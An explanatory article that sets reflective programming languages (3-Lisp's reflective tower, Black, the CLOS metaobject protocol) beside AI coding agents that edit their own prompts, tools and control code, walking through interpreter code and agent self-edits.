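# What reflective programming languages teach about agents that modify their own scaffolding

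## What are reflection and an agent's scaffolding?

In computing, reflection is a running program's ability to inspect and change itself, including the rules by which it runs. Most programming languages offer a little reflection, but a few, which researchers began to build in the early 1980s, are designed around it. The usual example is 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp that Brian Cantwell Smith described in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984). A 3-Lisp program can access the state of the interpreter running it and change what happens next.

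AI agents have recently acquired something similar. An agent is a large language model plus ordinary software, and in many recent systems the agent rewrites that software, including its instructions, its tools, and the code that controls when the model runs. The model itself usually doesn't change. People who build such agents now face problems that language designers worked on forty years ago, about circularity and how much of a system to leave open to change. It is less obvious whether the old answers still apply, since a language model doesn't follow exact rules as a Lisp interpreter does.

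### How an interpreter runs an expression

A program is text that prescribes a computation. Something has to carry the text out, and an interpreter is a program that does so directly, reading another program piece by piece and performing each step. Here is a very small program in Scheme, another Lisp dialect:

`(+ 1 (* 2 3))`

Lisp puts the operation before its operands, so `(+ 1 (* 2 3))` is the sum of 1 and the product of 2 and 3. To evaluate it, the interpreter looks up `+` in the environment, a table that pairs names with their current meanings, and finds the procedure for addition. Racket's *Overview of Scheme* points out that `+` is a regular name with no special place in the grammar. A program's behavior therefore depends on the environment as well as the text. If the environment paired `+` with subtraction, the same text would give −5 instead of 7.

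To evaluate `(+ 1 (* 2 3))`, the interpreter must work out `(* 2 3)` before it can finish the addition. The continuation of `(* 2 3)` is the work that remains after the multiplication, which is to add 1 to the result and go on from there. The multiplication yields 6, and the continuation adds 1 to get 7. Aalborg University's *Functional Programming in Scheme* has nearly the same example, where the continuation of `(* 4 3)` inside `(+ 5 (* 4 3))` is "the adding of 5". Strictly, a continuation covers the whole future of the computation, so here it also includes printing the 7 on the screen.

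Most languages hide continuations from the program. Scheme lets a program capture one and use it, sometimes with surprising results. In an example from Racket, a program has two additions pending, "add 2" and then "add 1". It has already captured the continuation that consists of "add 1" alone, and it passes the number 3 to that continuation. The answer is 4, because using the captured continuation discards the pending "add 2".

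A program that can read and replace its environment and its continuation has a great deal of control over itself. Lisp's notation makes this easier. An expression in parentheses is also a list, the language's ordinary data structure, and a quotation mark in front of the expression makes Scheme return the list instead of computing the answer. Lisp code can therefore take apart and build other Lisp code. Agents have an equivalent convenience because their source code is text, which language models can read and write.

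### Smith's three requirements

A program needs more than the ability to mention itself to be reflective. Smith set three requirements for reflection, and he thought the Lisps of his day had never met all three together in a principled way.

First, a reflective system needs an account of itself that includes a theory of its own operations, not just a name for itself. For Lisp, Smith chose the theory of environments and continuations. Second, the account must be causally connected to the system, so that changing the system changes the account and revising the account changes the system. Smith compares this connection to a magic kingdom where any cake yields its recipe and any recipe yields its cake. Third, the system needs a vantage point far enough from its own activity to bring it into focus and close enough to see the details.

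His best illustration is a canoeist who capsizes in difficult rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs a description of what she was doing when the boat went over, because a general description of herself as a canoeist would be useless. Her thinking then has to change how she paddles. She also needs a place to think that is out of the current but still beside the water, which the shore provides.

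Programmers had been improvising all of this for years in debuggers, the tools that pause a running program and show its state. A debugger reads the records of the procedure calls in progress, which are accurate without extra effort because the program depends on them to run. It can also write new values into those records, which provides the other direction of the causal connection. Debuggers were weakest in their vantage point. Smith describes them working carefully around their own entries in the same records to keep those entries from interfering with their work.

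Pattie Maes illustrates causal connection with a robot arm in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987). A program that steers the arm stores numbers for the arm's position. The program and the arm are causally connected if pushing the arm changes the numbers and changing the numbers moves the arm. For Maes, a reflective system is one that is causally connected to itself.

The definition excludes some things that look reflective. Lisp programmers had long written metacircular interpreters, which are interpreters for Lisp written in Lisp. Such an interpreter describes how Lisp works in general, but it has no link to the particular Lisp process running it. Smith notes that if the underlying interpreter has given a variable a value, the metacircular one cannot look it up. 3-Lisp supplies this link with a stack of interpreters, each running the one below, which Smith called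 a reflective tower.

Maes observed that an easy way to guarantee the connection between the description and the implementation is to make them the same thing. If the code that describes the interpreter is also the code that runs, the two always match. The drawback is that the same code must be clear enough to reason about and fast enough to execute, and these aims often conflict. Alternatively, the description can consist of statements about the system, such as a requirement that a computation finish within some time limit, and the interpreter must then find a way to satisfy them. Maes thought it was an open question how far anyone could build such a system.

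### Reading oneself and changing oneself

Smith's causal connection has two directions, and a system may have only one of them. Lecture slides from the University of Bern give the standard terms, taken from a 1993 chapter by Bobrow, Gabriel and White. Introspection is a program's ability to observe and reason about its own state. Intercession is its ability to modify that state or to change how the interpreter interprets the program. Both depend on reification, which turns hidden state into data the program can handle. In the small expression above, a program that obtained "add 1" as data would have reified its continuation. Examining it would be introspection, and replacing it with "add 100" would be intercession.

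According to the Bern slides, most languages allow some introspection but few allow much intercession. Everyday software likewise reads its own state more than it changes itself. Maes's list of common kinds of reflective computation includes keeping performance statistics and tracing a program's steps, which only read the program's state, and self-optimisation and the self-modification of learning systems, which change the program. Changing the program is riskier because a mistake may damage the part that would have caught it, whereas a mistake in reading produces a wrong report that someone may catch later.

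### A frozen model and its scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces text. It carries nothing over from one call to the next, and on its own it cannot open a file. What turns it into an agent is the scaffold, the software around it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent at time *t* as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, and Σ for the scaffold. They divide the scaffold into four parts:

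- prompts, the standing instructions that go to the model along with each task;
- memory, the stored notes together with the rules for retrieving and updating them;
- tools, the functions that the model can call, with the format for calling them;
- control logic, the code that routes and schedules the work and enforces limits on it.

Ren and colleagues mention "harness" as another common word for the scaffold. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" more narrowly, for one component of an agent's architecture, and counts memory and tools separately as "assets". The broad sense is more useful for a comparison with programming languages because it covers everything about the agent except the weights.

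A frozen model is a language model whose weights the agent cannot change, often because the agent reaches the model over the internet and the weights sit on a company's servers. In the survey's notation, the update changes only Σ and leaves θ the same. Other self-improving systems retrain their weights. Ren and colleagues treat that as a separate route, which is slower and more expensive but has more lasting effects, while edits to a scaffold are quick and usually easy to undo.

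An agent's scaffold determines what text the model receives, which actions it can take, and how the surrounding code acts on its output. Changing any of these changes the agent's behavior, even if the model's weights stay the same. A change counts as a self-edit only if it lasts beyond the current task, as when the agent revises the file that holds its standing instructions. Revising a plan is ordinary work, because the plan, like the conversation so far, is part of the working state that the agent mostly discards when the task ends.

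### A coding agent gives itself a search tool

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own source code. The agent began with tools for opening, closing and overwriting files, a tool for running shell commands, a calculator, and a few others for managing its work. Each round started with a test on benchmark problems. The best-scoring agent so far then read the records of earlier versions, chose an improvement, and edited the codebase to produce the next version. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet through the provider's API, so it could not change the model's weights.

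In one of the benchmarks, the agent had to find where a given name is defined in a codebase, down to the line and column. At the ninth iteration, it wrote itself a tool that parses Python files into syntax trees, the nested structure that Lisp makes visible with parentheses, and finds the definition there. The score went from 33% to 40%, and reached 43% two iterations later.

The gain is modest, and Robeyns and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to bad data, since some of the names belonged to libraries that were not installed. Over the same step, the agent's score on 50 real software issues rose from 27% to 47%, but it was back at 27% by the thirteenth iteration, so the rise is weak evidence about any one tool.

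An added tool generally has two parts. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), another coding agent that edits itself, each tool file must contain one function that returns a description of the tool and another that does the tool's job and returns a string. When the agent of Robeyns and colleagues next starts, its code assembles a system prompt that lists the available tools, now including the locator. To look up a definition, the model writes a call to the locator. The control code detects the call, runs the function, and adds the result to the text that the model sees next. The agent gains the tool without any change to the model's weights.

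None of this affects the process that made the edit, which loaded its code before the change and keeps running the old version. The builders evidently met this confusion in practice. A second model watches the agent as it works, and if an agent editing its own code tries to test a new tool by calling it directly, the second model is instructed to intervene at once and tell the agent to start a fresh copy or write a test script. *Gödel Agent*, an earlier system that Robeyns and colleagues discuss, can modify small parts of itself while it runs. *Object-Oriented Reflective Metalevel Architectures* defines causal connection so that a change to the self-description shows up in behaviour immediately. On a strict reading, then, only Gödel Agent has the full causal connection of the two systems. The delay in the other system is useful, however, because somebody can check a change before it takes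 effect.

Most of a coding agent's edits have nothing to do with reflection. Zhou and colleagues separate the software that an agent produces from the agent's own reusable configuration. Fixing a bug in a customer's repository changes the software. The locator changed the agent's configuration, and later runs used it. They also separate a proposed configuration from an adopted one, because a system may discard a proposal. The gate is the check that a proposal must pass to be adopted.

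### The questions the two fields share

Suppose the agent then rewrites the control code that runs its tools. That code is a Python program, and a Python interpreter runs it. The interpreter is also a program, which the agent could in principle edit, but then something else would have to run the edited interpreter. A 3-Lisp program that changes its interpreter is in the same position. Both cases raise the question of what runs the interpreter and whether the series of interpreters ends.

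A proof would be the most convincing way to check a change before it takes effect, but agents today mostly rely on an evaluator, the tests and scoring code that determine whether the changed version counts as better. The benchmarks that scored the locator are one example. But an evaluator is software too, and it may be in files that the agent can write to.

Every system of this kind has a fixed boundary between what it may change in itself and what it may not, whether or not its designers chose that boundary deliberately. The agent with the locator couldn't change its weights because a company kept them on its own servers. A language designer, by contrast, has to decide where the boundary goes and give a reason.

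## How does a 3-Lisp program change its own interpreter?

The core of 3-Lisp is a metacircular interpreter. Smith's doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), worked out how to connect this interpreter to the program it is running. The version he published in 1984 is 34 lines long, and he calls line 18 the essence of 3-Lisp. Most of the other lines would look familiar in a Lisp textbook, but readers need them to understand line 18.

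### NORMALISE and REDUCE

Two procedures do most of the work. NORMALISE receives an expression, an environment and a continuation, and what it does next depends on the kind of expression. With small simplifications and one variable renamed, this is the code that des Rivìeres and Smith gave in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (1984):

```
(define NORMALISE
  (lambda [expr env cont]
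    (cond [(normal expr) (cont expr)]
          [(atom expr)   (cont (binding expr env))]
          [(rail expr)   (normalise-rail expr env cont)]
          [(pair expr)   (reduce (car expr) (cdr expr) env cont)])))
```

The word `cond` introduces a list of tests, which the interpreter tries in order. An expression in normal form, such as the numeral `7`, needs no more work, so NORMALISE passes it straight to the continuation. An atom is a name, and NORMALISE looks up its meaning in the environment. A rail is a sequence in square brackets, and a helper procedure works through its elements from left to right. A pair is a procedure together with its arguments, like `(* 2 3)`. NORMALISE splits the pair in two and gives both parts to REDUCE:

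```
(define REDUCE
  (lambda [proc args env cont]
    (normalise proc env
      (lambda [proc!]
        (if (reflective proc!)
            ((de-reflect proc!) args env cont)   ; line 18
            (normalise args env
              (lambda [args!]
                (if (primitive proc!)
                    (cont (proc! . args!))       ; built in
                    (normalise (body proc!)      ; user-defined
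                               (bind (pattern proc!) args!
                                     (environment proc!))
                               cont)))))))))
```

An exclamation mark at the end of a name indicates something that the interpreter has already normalised.

The earlier sum, `(+ 1 (* 2 3))`, is a pair, so NORMALISE calls REDUCE with `+` as the procedure and `[1 (* 2 3)]` as the arguments. REDUCE normalises `+` first, and the lookup produces a closure, a record of the procedure's parameters, its body, and the environment in which the programmer defined it. Addition is not reflective, so REDUCE goes on to normalise the arguments. The numeral `1` is already in normal form, and `(* 2 3)` goes through the same steps to become `6`. Addition is one of about 35 primitives, procedures with no 3-Lisp definition for the interpreter to work through, so REDUCE performs it directly and passes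 `7` to the continuation.

A user-defined procedure takes the last branch. Suppose `double` has the parameter `x` and the body `(+ x x)`. For `(double 4)`, REDUCE extends the closure's environment by binding `x` to `4`, then normalises the body in that extended environment.

The continuation of `(* 2 3)`, which is to add 1 and carry on, is now an actual procedure, the value of `cont` while the interpreter works on the multiplication. Many metacircular interpreters have no such procedure. Des Rivières (1983), in an earlier draft of *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, points out that the standard interpreter for Lisp 1.5 passes the environment explicitly but keeps track of pending work through its own unfinished procedure calls. Smith notes that a reflective language based on such an interpreter could not let programs affect the flow of control. A program can access only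 what its interpreter handles as data, so even 3-Lisp programs cannot access some things, such as error handling.

### Procedures that run inside the interpreter

So far this is an ordinary interpreter. Line 18 handles reflective procedures, which a programmer creates by writing `lambda reflect` in place of `lambda simple`, the full form for ordinary procedures. When REDUCE reaches a reflective procedure, it leaves the arguments as they are and removes the tag that marks the procedure as reflective. It then calls the procedure directly, as if it were one of the interpreter's own subroutines, instead of interpreting its body. REDUCE passes it `args`, `env` and `cont`, which it already has. Only line 18 calls reflective procedures, so every one of them has to accept exactly those three values.

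Smith's smallest example is a procedure that takes no arguments and always produces 3:

`(define THREE (lambda reflect [[] env cont] (cont '3)))`

The expression `(+ 11 (three))` gives 14. This toy example shows that a reflective procedure determines what happens next. If THREE did not call `cont`, the addition would never take place.

Other reflective procedures depend on receiving their arguments before the interpreter normalises them. BOUND reports whether a name is defined at the point of the call. An ordinary procedure couldn't do this, because the interpreter would look up the name first, and an undefined name would cause an error. Similarly, if IF were an ordinary procedure, the interpreter would run both branches before IF could choose one. As a reflective procedure, IF normalises only the condition, picks a branch, and calls NORMALISE on that branch with the environment and continuation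 it received. Most Lisps have IF built in, but a 3-Lisp user can define it, along with QUOTE and even LAMBDA, though a non-circular definition of LAMBDA takes more care.

Smith also gives a small debugger, BREAK, which prints its argument and starts a new loop that reads and answers what the user types. In that loop, the names `env` and `cont` refer to the variables and the pending work of the program that called BREAK. The user can inspect these and then call `return` with a value, which becomes the result of the call to BREAK, and the program continues. Unlike the debuggers for other Lisps, BREAK doesn't depend on how a particular implementation stores its records of procedure calls.

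### CATCH, line by line

CATCH lets a program abandon a computation halfway and supply a different answer. Here is the definition from des Rivìeres's draft, with line numbers:

```
1  (define CATCH
2    (lambda reflect [[escape-name exp] env cont]
3      (normalise exp
4        (bind escape-name
5          (lambda reflect [[throw-exp] env2 junk]
6            (normalise throw-exp env2 cont))
7          env)
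8        cont)))
```

And here, slightly shortened, is the program that Smith uses to try it out:

```
(+ 2 (catch punt
       (* 3 (/ 4 (if (= x 1)
                     (punt 15)
                     (- x 1))))))
```

If `x` is 1, then `(- x 1)` is 0 and the division is impossible, so the program abandons the whole product and uses 15 instead.

The user's program is at level 0 and the interpreter running it is at level 1. The definition of CATCH is part of the user's program, so it starts as level 0 text. When the level 1 interpreter processes lines 1 and 2, it makes a closure, tags it as reflective, and stores it under the name `catch`. Nothing from line 3 onwards runs yet.

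Later the interpreter reaches `(catch punt ...)` in the middle of the addition. REDUCE looks up `catch`, finds the reflective tag, and calls the procedure. The body of CATCH is now running at level 1, and the parameters in line 2 have their values. `escape-name` is the name `punt`, `exp` is the unevaluated text of the multiplication, and `env` contains the user's variables, including `x`. `cont` is the work that remains outside CATCH, which is to add the result to 2 and continue with the rest of the program.

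Line 3, still at level 1, calls NORMALISE on the multiplication. This restarts level 0, because the interpreter is again processing the user's expression. Lines 4 to 7 supply an environment that has everything in `env` plus an entry for `punt`. Line 8 supplies the original continuation, so if the multiplication finishes normally, its result goes to the addition. If `x` is 3, the multiplication finishes normally. The division gives 2, the multiplication gives 6, and the program's answer is 8.

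Now suppose `x` is 1. IF is also reflective, so it runs at level 1, where it finds that the condition holds and calls NORMALISE on `(punt 15)`. The continuation has grown and now divides 4 by the result, multiplies by 3, and then adds 2. REDUCE looks up `punt` and finds the procedure from line 5, which is reflective too, so its body also runs at level 1. Its third parameter receives the continuation but is named `junk` because the code never uses it.

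Line 6 normalises `punt`'s argument in `env2`, the environment at the point of escape, so the program could equally have written `(punt (+ x 14))`. The result goes to `cont`. Because line 6 is inside the definition of CATCH, `cont` has the value it had when CATCH was called, which is "add to 2 and carry on", so the answer is 17. The division and the multiplication never happen, because nothing calls the continuation that contained them.

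Lisp designers normally have to build an operator like `catch` into the language. A 3-Lisp user can add it in eight lines, and others can then use it without knowing that continuations exist.

### The tower

While the body of CATCH runs at level 1, something has to run it. Its parameters are variables, and some environment has to hold them. There is also work waiting for it to finish. In 3-Lisp, the body of CATCH runs on another copy of the same interpreter, at level 2. The copy at level 2 is a 3-Lisp program as well, so a copy at level 3 runs it, and so on without end. This is the reflective tower. All the copies have the same code, but each has its own environment and continuation. At the moment when line 3 of CATCH is about to run, the tower looks like this:

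| Level | Code at this level | What its variables hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the user's program | `x`, with the value 1 |
| 1 | NORMALISE, REDUCE and the body of CATCH | parts of the user's program, with its environment and continuation |
| 2 | NORMALISE and REDUCE | parts of the code at level 1, such as line 3 of CATCH, with its environment and continuation |
| 3 | NORMALISE and REDUCE | parts of the code at level 2, with its environment and continuation |

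Writing the interpreter in another language would avoid the tower, but des Rivières rejects this because programs could then never reflect on the running of the interpreter itself. With a single language, a reflective procedure can itself use reflective procedures. For example, if someone puts a call to BREAK inside CATCH, the debugger runs at level 2 and displays `escape-name`, `exp` and the other variables of level 1.

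The separate environments also give a program the vantage point Smith wanted. A variable called `x` inside CATCH doesn't collide with the user's `x`, because the two are on different levels.

A user can see the levels at the terminal. Des Rivières and Smith define a reflective procedure called QUIT, which ignores its continuation and returns the word DONE. The 3-Lisp prompt normally begins with 1, the level of the interpreter that reads what the user types. After the user types `(quit)`, the answer and the next prompt both begin with 2. The level 1 interpreter was itself a running program, and QUIT made it finish, so level 2 printed the result. Typing `(+ 2 (quit))` at the new prompt finishes level 2 in the same way and brings up level 3. The user can then start new interpreters and choose their numbers, and one in the session is numbered 2001.

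Smith gives two accounts of how many levels are running and shows no preference, since the program behaves the same under both. In one, a single process moves up a level at each reflective call and later comes back down. In the other, every level runs at once, just as a text editor runs at the same time as its interpreter. Smith's thesis defines what a reflective procedure receives as the environment and continuation that would have existed if the level above had been running explicitly the whole time. An actual computer builds the upper levels only when a program needs them.

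### Why Smith separated symbols from what they stand for

The code above leaves out two marks, ↑ and ↓, that appear in the real interpreter. They deal with a problem that arises whenever code from one level runs at the next.

*3-lisp*, a page about a port of Smith's original program to modern Common Lisp, illustrates the problem with a machine-code simulator that runs on the same type of processor it simulates. The simulator uses the real register R0 for its own work, so it keeps the simulated program's R0 somewhere in memory. Similarly, a subroutine that is at one address for the simulated program is at a different address for the simulator. Suppose the simulated processor gets a new instruction that makes the simulator call one of the simulated program's subroutines. The instruction gives the simulated program's address for the subroutine, so the simulator will call the wrong location unless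 it has a systematic way to translate.

In 3-Lisp, the translation is between an expression and what it stands for. A user's program that contains `3` is about the number three. The interpreter that runs it is about the program, so it treats `3` as a numeral, a piece of text. A quotation mark shows the difference, with `3` standing for the number and `'3` for the numeral. Des Rivières explains that ↑ adds a quotation mark and ↓ removes one. The line in REDUCE that handles primitives is really `(cont ↑(↓proc! . ↓args!))`. It converts the closure and the numerals to the function and the numbers, does the arithmetic, and converts the result back to a numeral. Line 18 has a ↓ in front of `(de-reflect proc!)` because a closure is a record and the interpreter needs the function it represents. The definition of CATCH has an ↑ at line 5 for the opposite reason, since environments store closures.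 IF needs a ↓ to choose a branch because the interpreter has `$F`, the symbol for falsity, which isn't itself false.

Other Lisps didn't keep expressions separate from what they stand for. Smith's example is `(+ 1 '2)`, which asks for the sum of a number and a numeral. According to him, every Lisp in existence in 1984 returned 3, whereas 3-Lisp treats it as an error. He traced the problem to evaluation, Lisp's central operation. If an expression stands for another expression, evaluation returns that expression. If it stands for something outside the machine, such as a number, evaluation can only return another expression for the same number. So `'3` and `3` both evaluate to `3`.

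This does little harm in arithmetic, but it is dangerous in a program that handles code. Evaluating `'(+ 2 3)` once gives the list `(+ 2 3)`, and evaluating that list gives 5. A reflective program often passes pieces of code between procedures. If it evaluates them once too often, it runs code that the programmer only wanted to store, and if it skips an evaluation, it treats unprocessed code as a result. Tests that use only numbers can miss the mistake, because `3` evaluates to `3` any number of times, so a programmer might not discover it until the program first handles code.

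Smith's remedy was to replace evaluation with normalisation, which returns the simplest expression that stands for the same thing as the original. `(+ 2 2)` normalises to `4`, and `'(+ 2 3)` normalises to itself. Moving between text and what it stands for requires an explicit step, usually ↑ or ↓, so a reader can see in the code where it happens. Separating the two took up most of Smith's effort. His thesis has over 300 pages on 2-Lisp, a dialect that makes the separation but has no reflective procedures, and about 130 on adding them to get 3-Lisp.

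Smith's 2026 book *Computational Reflections* adds a case where ordinary evaluation makes a program's description of itself false. Suppose a program uses `(represents '3 3)` to record that the numeral `3` represents the number three. Ordinary Lisp evaluates both arguments, which turns the record into the false claim that 3 represents itself.

In the same book, Smith says he was "wildly mistaken" to expect programmers to find the separation obviously sensible. By his account, constantly distinguishing numbers, numerals and quoted numerals made 3-Lisp unusable in practice, and its way of thinking was so foreign to programmers that few understood it. He still believes a coherent reflective system has to separate what its symbols mean from what the machine does with them.

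Des Rivières noted in 1983 that the two parts of the design were independent, and that someone could build a reflective tower on a Lisp with ordinary evaluation. Later designers did so. Confusing text with results is still just as dangerous in those languages, because the programmer has to keep track of which is which without help from the language.

### Changing the interpreter for good

A reflective procedure in 3-Lisp adds to the interpreter without changing REDUCE, and it takes effect only when an expression calls it. Suppose a programmer wants `(2 3 4)` to mean 2 times 3 times 4. Normally this is an error, because 2 is not a procedure. The programmer could write a reflective procedure that contains modified copies of NORMALISE and REDUCE and uses them to run its argument. The new rule would apply to the expression inside that call, and `(2 3 4)` would still be an error in the rest of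 the program.

The languages that followed 3-Lisp took some time to let programs change the interpreter's rules. Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand published Brown in 1984, in a paper subtitled "Reflection without Metaphysics". Brown keeps 3-Lisp's mechanism but drops Smith's theory of what expressions stand for. It splits the mechanism into two operations. One reifies the current expression, environment and continuation as data, and the other makes that data the state of the running program. Olivier Danvy and Karoline Malmkjær followed with Blond in 1988. In both languages, the switch between levels is explained by a metacontinuation, a record of the work waiting at all the levels above the current one. Going up a level removes the nearest entry from the record, and coming down puts an entry back. Both languages give a program access to the state of its computation but leave the interpreter's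 rules fixed.

Black, which Kenichi Asai, Satoshi Matsuoka and Akinori Yonezawa described in 1996, lets a program change the interpreter's rules. The procedures that make up the interpreter are stored in ordinary variables one level above the program. The program uses the form `(em ...)` to run an expression at that level, where it can assign new values to these variables with `set!`, Scheme's assignment command. In an example from *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026), a program changes `base-apply`, the variable that holds the rule for applying a procedure to its arguments. The new procedure multiplies the items if the first is a number and otherwise does what the old one did. After that, `(2 3 4)` gives 24, and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. In Amin's own version of Black, the program must also supply a proof before the change takes effect.

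Unlike in 3-Lisp, the code affected by the change doesn't have to mention it. After the assignment, every application at level 0 goes through the new rule, including those in existing procedures. A programmer can therefore study or alter a program without editing its text. For example, a programmer can replace the procedure that looks up variables with one that also counts how often the program looks up `n`, then run an existing Fibonacci procedure and read the total. With reflective calls alone, the programmer would have to run the whole procedure inside a modified interpreter or edit it wherever `n` appears.

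Purple, a later language from Amin and Rompf (2018), lets a running program change every aspect of how the language works. Purple can also compile user programs under the changed rules and recompile them if the rules change again.

A faulty assignment persists just as a correct one does. If the new `base-apply` handled only numbers, `(+ 1 2)` would stop working, along with every other call in the program. The tower limits the damage somewhat, because each level has its own `base-apply`, and the one at level 1 governs only the program at level 0. Changing how level 1 runs would take a nested `(em (em ...))`. Code at level 1 still runs under the intact `base-apply` at level 2, so it can restore the old procedure if the program saved a copy. But to make that repair, the program at level 0 has to reach level 1 by having its interpreter process an `em` expression. If the faulty assignment was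 to the procedure that recognises `em`, the program can no longer reach level 1, and someone working at a higher level has to make the repair.

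## How does a metaobject protocol open a language to change?

In Black, a single assignment changes every procedure call at level 0. Demers and Malenfant (1995), in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*, recall that by the early 1990s fully reflective languages clearly needed some structure to control their complexity, and that designers found it in object-oriented programming. The main result was *The Art of the Metaobject Protocol* (1991), in which Gregor Kiczales, Jim des Rivières and Daniel Bobrow, all at Xerox, presented a more restrained way to let programs change their language. Des Rivières had worked with Smith on 3-Lisp.

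A metaobject protocol is a documented interface through which programs change selected parts of how their language works. *The CLOS Metaobject Protocol* (1991) describes one for the Common Lisp Object System, or CLOS, the object-oriented part of Common Lisp. Kiczales, des Rivières and Bobrow had already tried much of the protocol with users of their own implementation. The book reports that these users' feedback left much of the design stable, though other parts still needed work. The protocol never became part of the Common Lisp standard, but many implementations include some version of it.

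### Classes and functions as objects

In CLOS, a class describes a kind of object and lists its slots, the fields that hold an object's data. A generic function is an operation with several bodies, called methods, each written for particular classes of argument. For example, `area` might have one method for circles and another for squares. When a program calls `area`, CLOS picks the methods that match the arguments. A class can also inherit slots and methods from other classes, called its superclasses.

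The protocol represents each program element, such as a class, slot definition, method or generic function, by an object called a metaobject, which exists while the program runs. The metaobject for a class holds its list of slots and superclasses, which a program can read. CLOS uses the same metaobject when it creates or reads an instance of the class, so the description always matches the implementation.

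A class is an object, so it is an instance of some class. A class whose instances are classes is a metaclass, and the default one is `standard-class`. Generic functions with methods for `standard-class` define how to create an object, read a slot or inherit from a superclass. A programmer can define a subclass of `standard-class` and give it a different method for one of these operations. *Metaobject protocols* (Kiczales, Ashley and colleagues, 1993) compares this to making a "virtual copy" of the language implementation and replacing one of its components.

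### A class that logs every read

Suppose a programmer wants a record of every read of a user's data. The 1991 book builds a metaclass for this purpose, and Losh (2022), in *Depending in Common Lisp*, gives a version for current systems. Shortened to cover only reads, it looks like this:

```
(defclass monitored-class (standard-class) ())        ; 1

(defmethod validate-superclass                        ; 2
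    ((class monitored-class) (super standard-class)) t)

(defmethod slot-value-using-class :before             ; 3
    ((class monitored-class) object slot)
  (format t "Reading ~A.~%" (slot-definition-name slot)))

(defclass user ()                                     ; 4
  ((id :initarg :id) (name :initarg :name))
  (:metaclass monitored-class))
```

Part 1 defines a metaclass that inherits everything from `standard-class`. Part 2 lets monitored classes inherit from ordinary ones, which CLOS otherwise doesn't allow. Even `user` needs this, because every class inherits from a built-in root class. Part 3 adds the logging in a `:before` method, which runs before the main method and whose result CLOS discards. Part 4 is an ordinary class definition except for its last line, which selects the new metaclass.

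Now a program creates a user `u` whose id is 1 and evaluates `(slot-value u 'id)`. The steps below follow SBCL's *Basic Implementation*, which documents the internals of a widely used Common Lisp system.

| Step | Compared with a standard class |
|---|---|
| `slot-value` finds the class of `u`, which is `user` | same |
| It searches the slots of `user` for one named `id` | same |
| It calls `slot-value-using-class` with the class, the object and the slot definition | same |
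| CLOS selects the methods that match these arguments | same rule, but it also finds the logging method |
| The logging method prints "Reading ID." | new |
| The standard method checks whether anyone has redefined `user`, finds the slot's location and returns 1 | same |

The third step passes the class as an argument even though `slot-value-using-class` could get it from the object. Kiczales and colleagues explain that passing the class lets methods depend on the metaclass. The class of `user` is `monitored-class`, so the logging method matches. For a class `product` with no `:metaclass` line, CLOS finds only the standard method and prints nothing.

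Writing to a slot goes through a separate generic function, and Losh adds a second method to log writes. Creating a user with an id and a name then prints two lines, because initialisation writes two slots. Logging code also has to avoid triggering itself, because if it read a monitored slot every time it ran, it would call itself endlessly.

### Keeping a change small

In Black, the programmer who counted lookups of `n` had to replace the lookup procedure for the whole program, whereas the logging metaclass affects only the classes that name it. Kiczales and colleagues call this textual locality, which means a programmer can easily mark which parts of the ordinary program should behave differently. They list five kinds of locality as rough design rules and admit that the five overlap.

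Textual locality and object locality concern where a change applies. Object locality lets a programmer affect individual objects, such as a single procedure in Scheme. Feature and strategy locality limit what a change affects. A programmer should be able to change how classes inherit slots without redefining the rest of inheritance, or change how objects are laid out in memory without affecting how CLOS chooses methods. Implementation locality requires the amount of code to be proportional to the size of the change. This is possible only if the language has a good default implementation, so that an extension can specify only how it differs.

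To test these rules on another language, Kiczales and colleagues built Ploy, a Scheme interpreter with a protocol of nine generic functions. They used the protocol to add monitored variables, control over the order of evaluation, values that trace their path through a program, and several other features, each in 8 to 30 lines. Ploy was an experiment that ignored speed, so it doesn't show whether such extensions can be fast.

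Layering also keeps extensions short. When a program calls a generic function in CLOS, the system finds the matching methods, sorts them, combines them into one procedure and runs it. In the protocol's upper layer, `compute-discriminating-function` produces the code for the whole process. In the layer below, `compute-applicable-methods` finds and sorts the methods, and `compute-effective-method` combines them. A programmer who wants a different sorting rule can replace just `compute-applicable-methods`. Someone with unusual needs can replace the upper layer, but then has to write more of the process.

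Kiczales and colleagues give the example of code written for Flavors and Loops, older object systems for Lisp. Most of it translated easily into CLOS, but the older systems used different rules to rank a class's superclasses, so a translated class could inherit the wrong method. Without a protocol, the programmer would have to rewrite the affected code or build Flavors again from scratch. In CLOS, one generic function, `compute-class-precedence-list`, determines the ranking. A metaclass with a new method for this function can give the translated classes their old ranking while other classes keep the standard one.

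The CLOS protocol covers much less than a reflective tower does. A 3-Lisp program can obtain its continuation and discard it, but the CLOS protocol has no function for that. It also gives no control over how Lisp binds variables or calls ordinary procedures. Programmers can change only what the designers chose to expose through documented functions.

### Rules for portable programs

CLOS implementers write much of CLOS in CLOS itself, so a careless change could break the code that carries out changes. Gabriel (2010), in *A Review of The Art of the Metaobject Protocol*, warns that a programmer who alters the running system too much may break it or no longer understand what it is doing. He says the CLOS designers left the protocol out of the standard partly because they found it hard to decide what to allow. Steve Haflich, an experienced Lisp implementer quoted by Beaudoin (2014) in *AMOP question*,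 gives a similar reason for restricting users: both the language and the protocol itself may depend on the protocol.

The book's specification therefore restricts portable programs, which are programs meant to run on any implementation of the protocol. lisp-docs' *Inheritance Structure Of Metaobject Classes* reproduces the general restrictions:

- A program must not redefine any class, generic function or method that the specification defines.
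- A new method on one of the protocol's generic functions must apply to at least one class, or one particular object, from outside the specification. The logging method is legal because it applies to `monitored-class`. The same method for `standard-class` would change every ordinary class, so the rule forbids it.
- A method may extend a standard method, running it and adding something, but it must normally return the standard method's result.
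- A method may override a standard method, replacing it altogether, only where the specification allows this. Related methods often have to change together.
- A program must define its methods for a new metaclass before creating any class with that metaclass, and it can't redefine the metaclass later.

Implementers have obligations too. They may insert their own classes or merge standard methods, but a user's class must still have its superclasses in the expected order, and methods must behave as specified. They also must not add slots whose names could clash with a user's.

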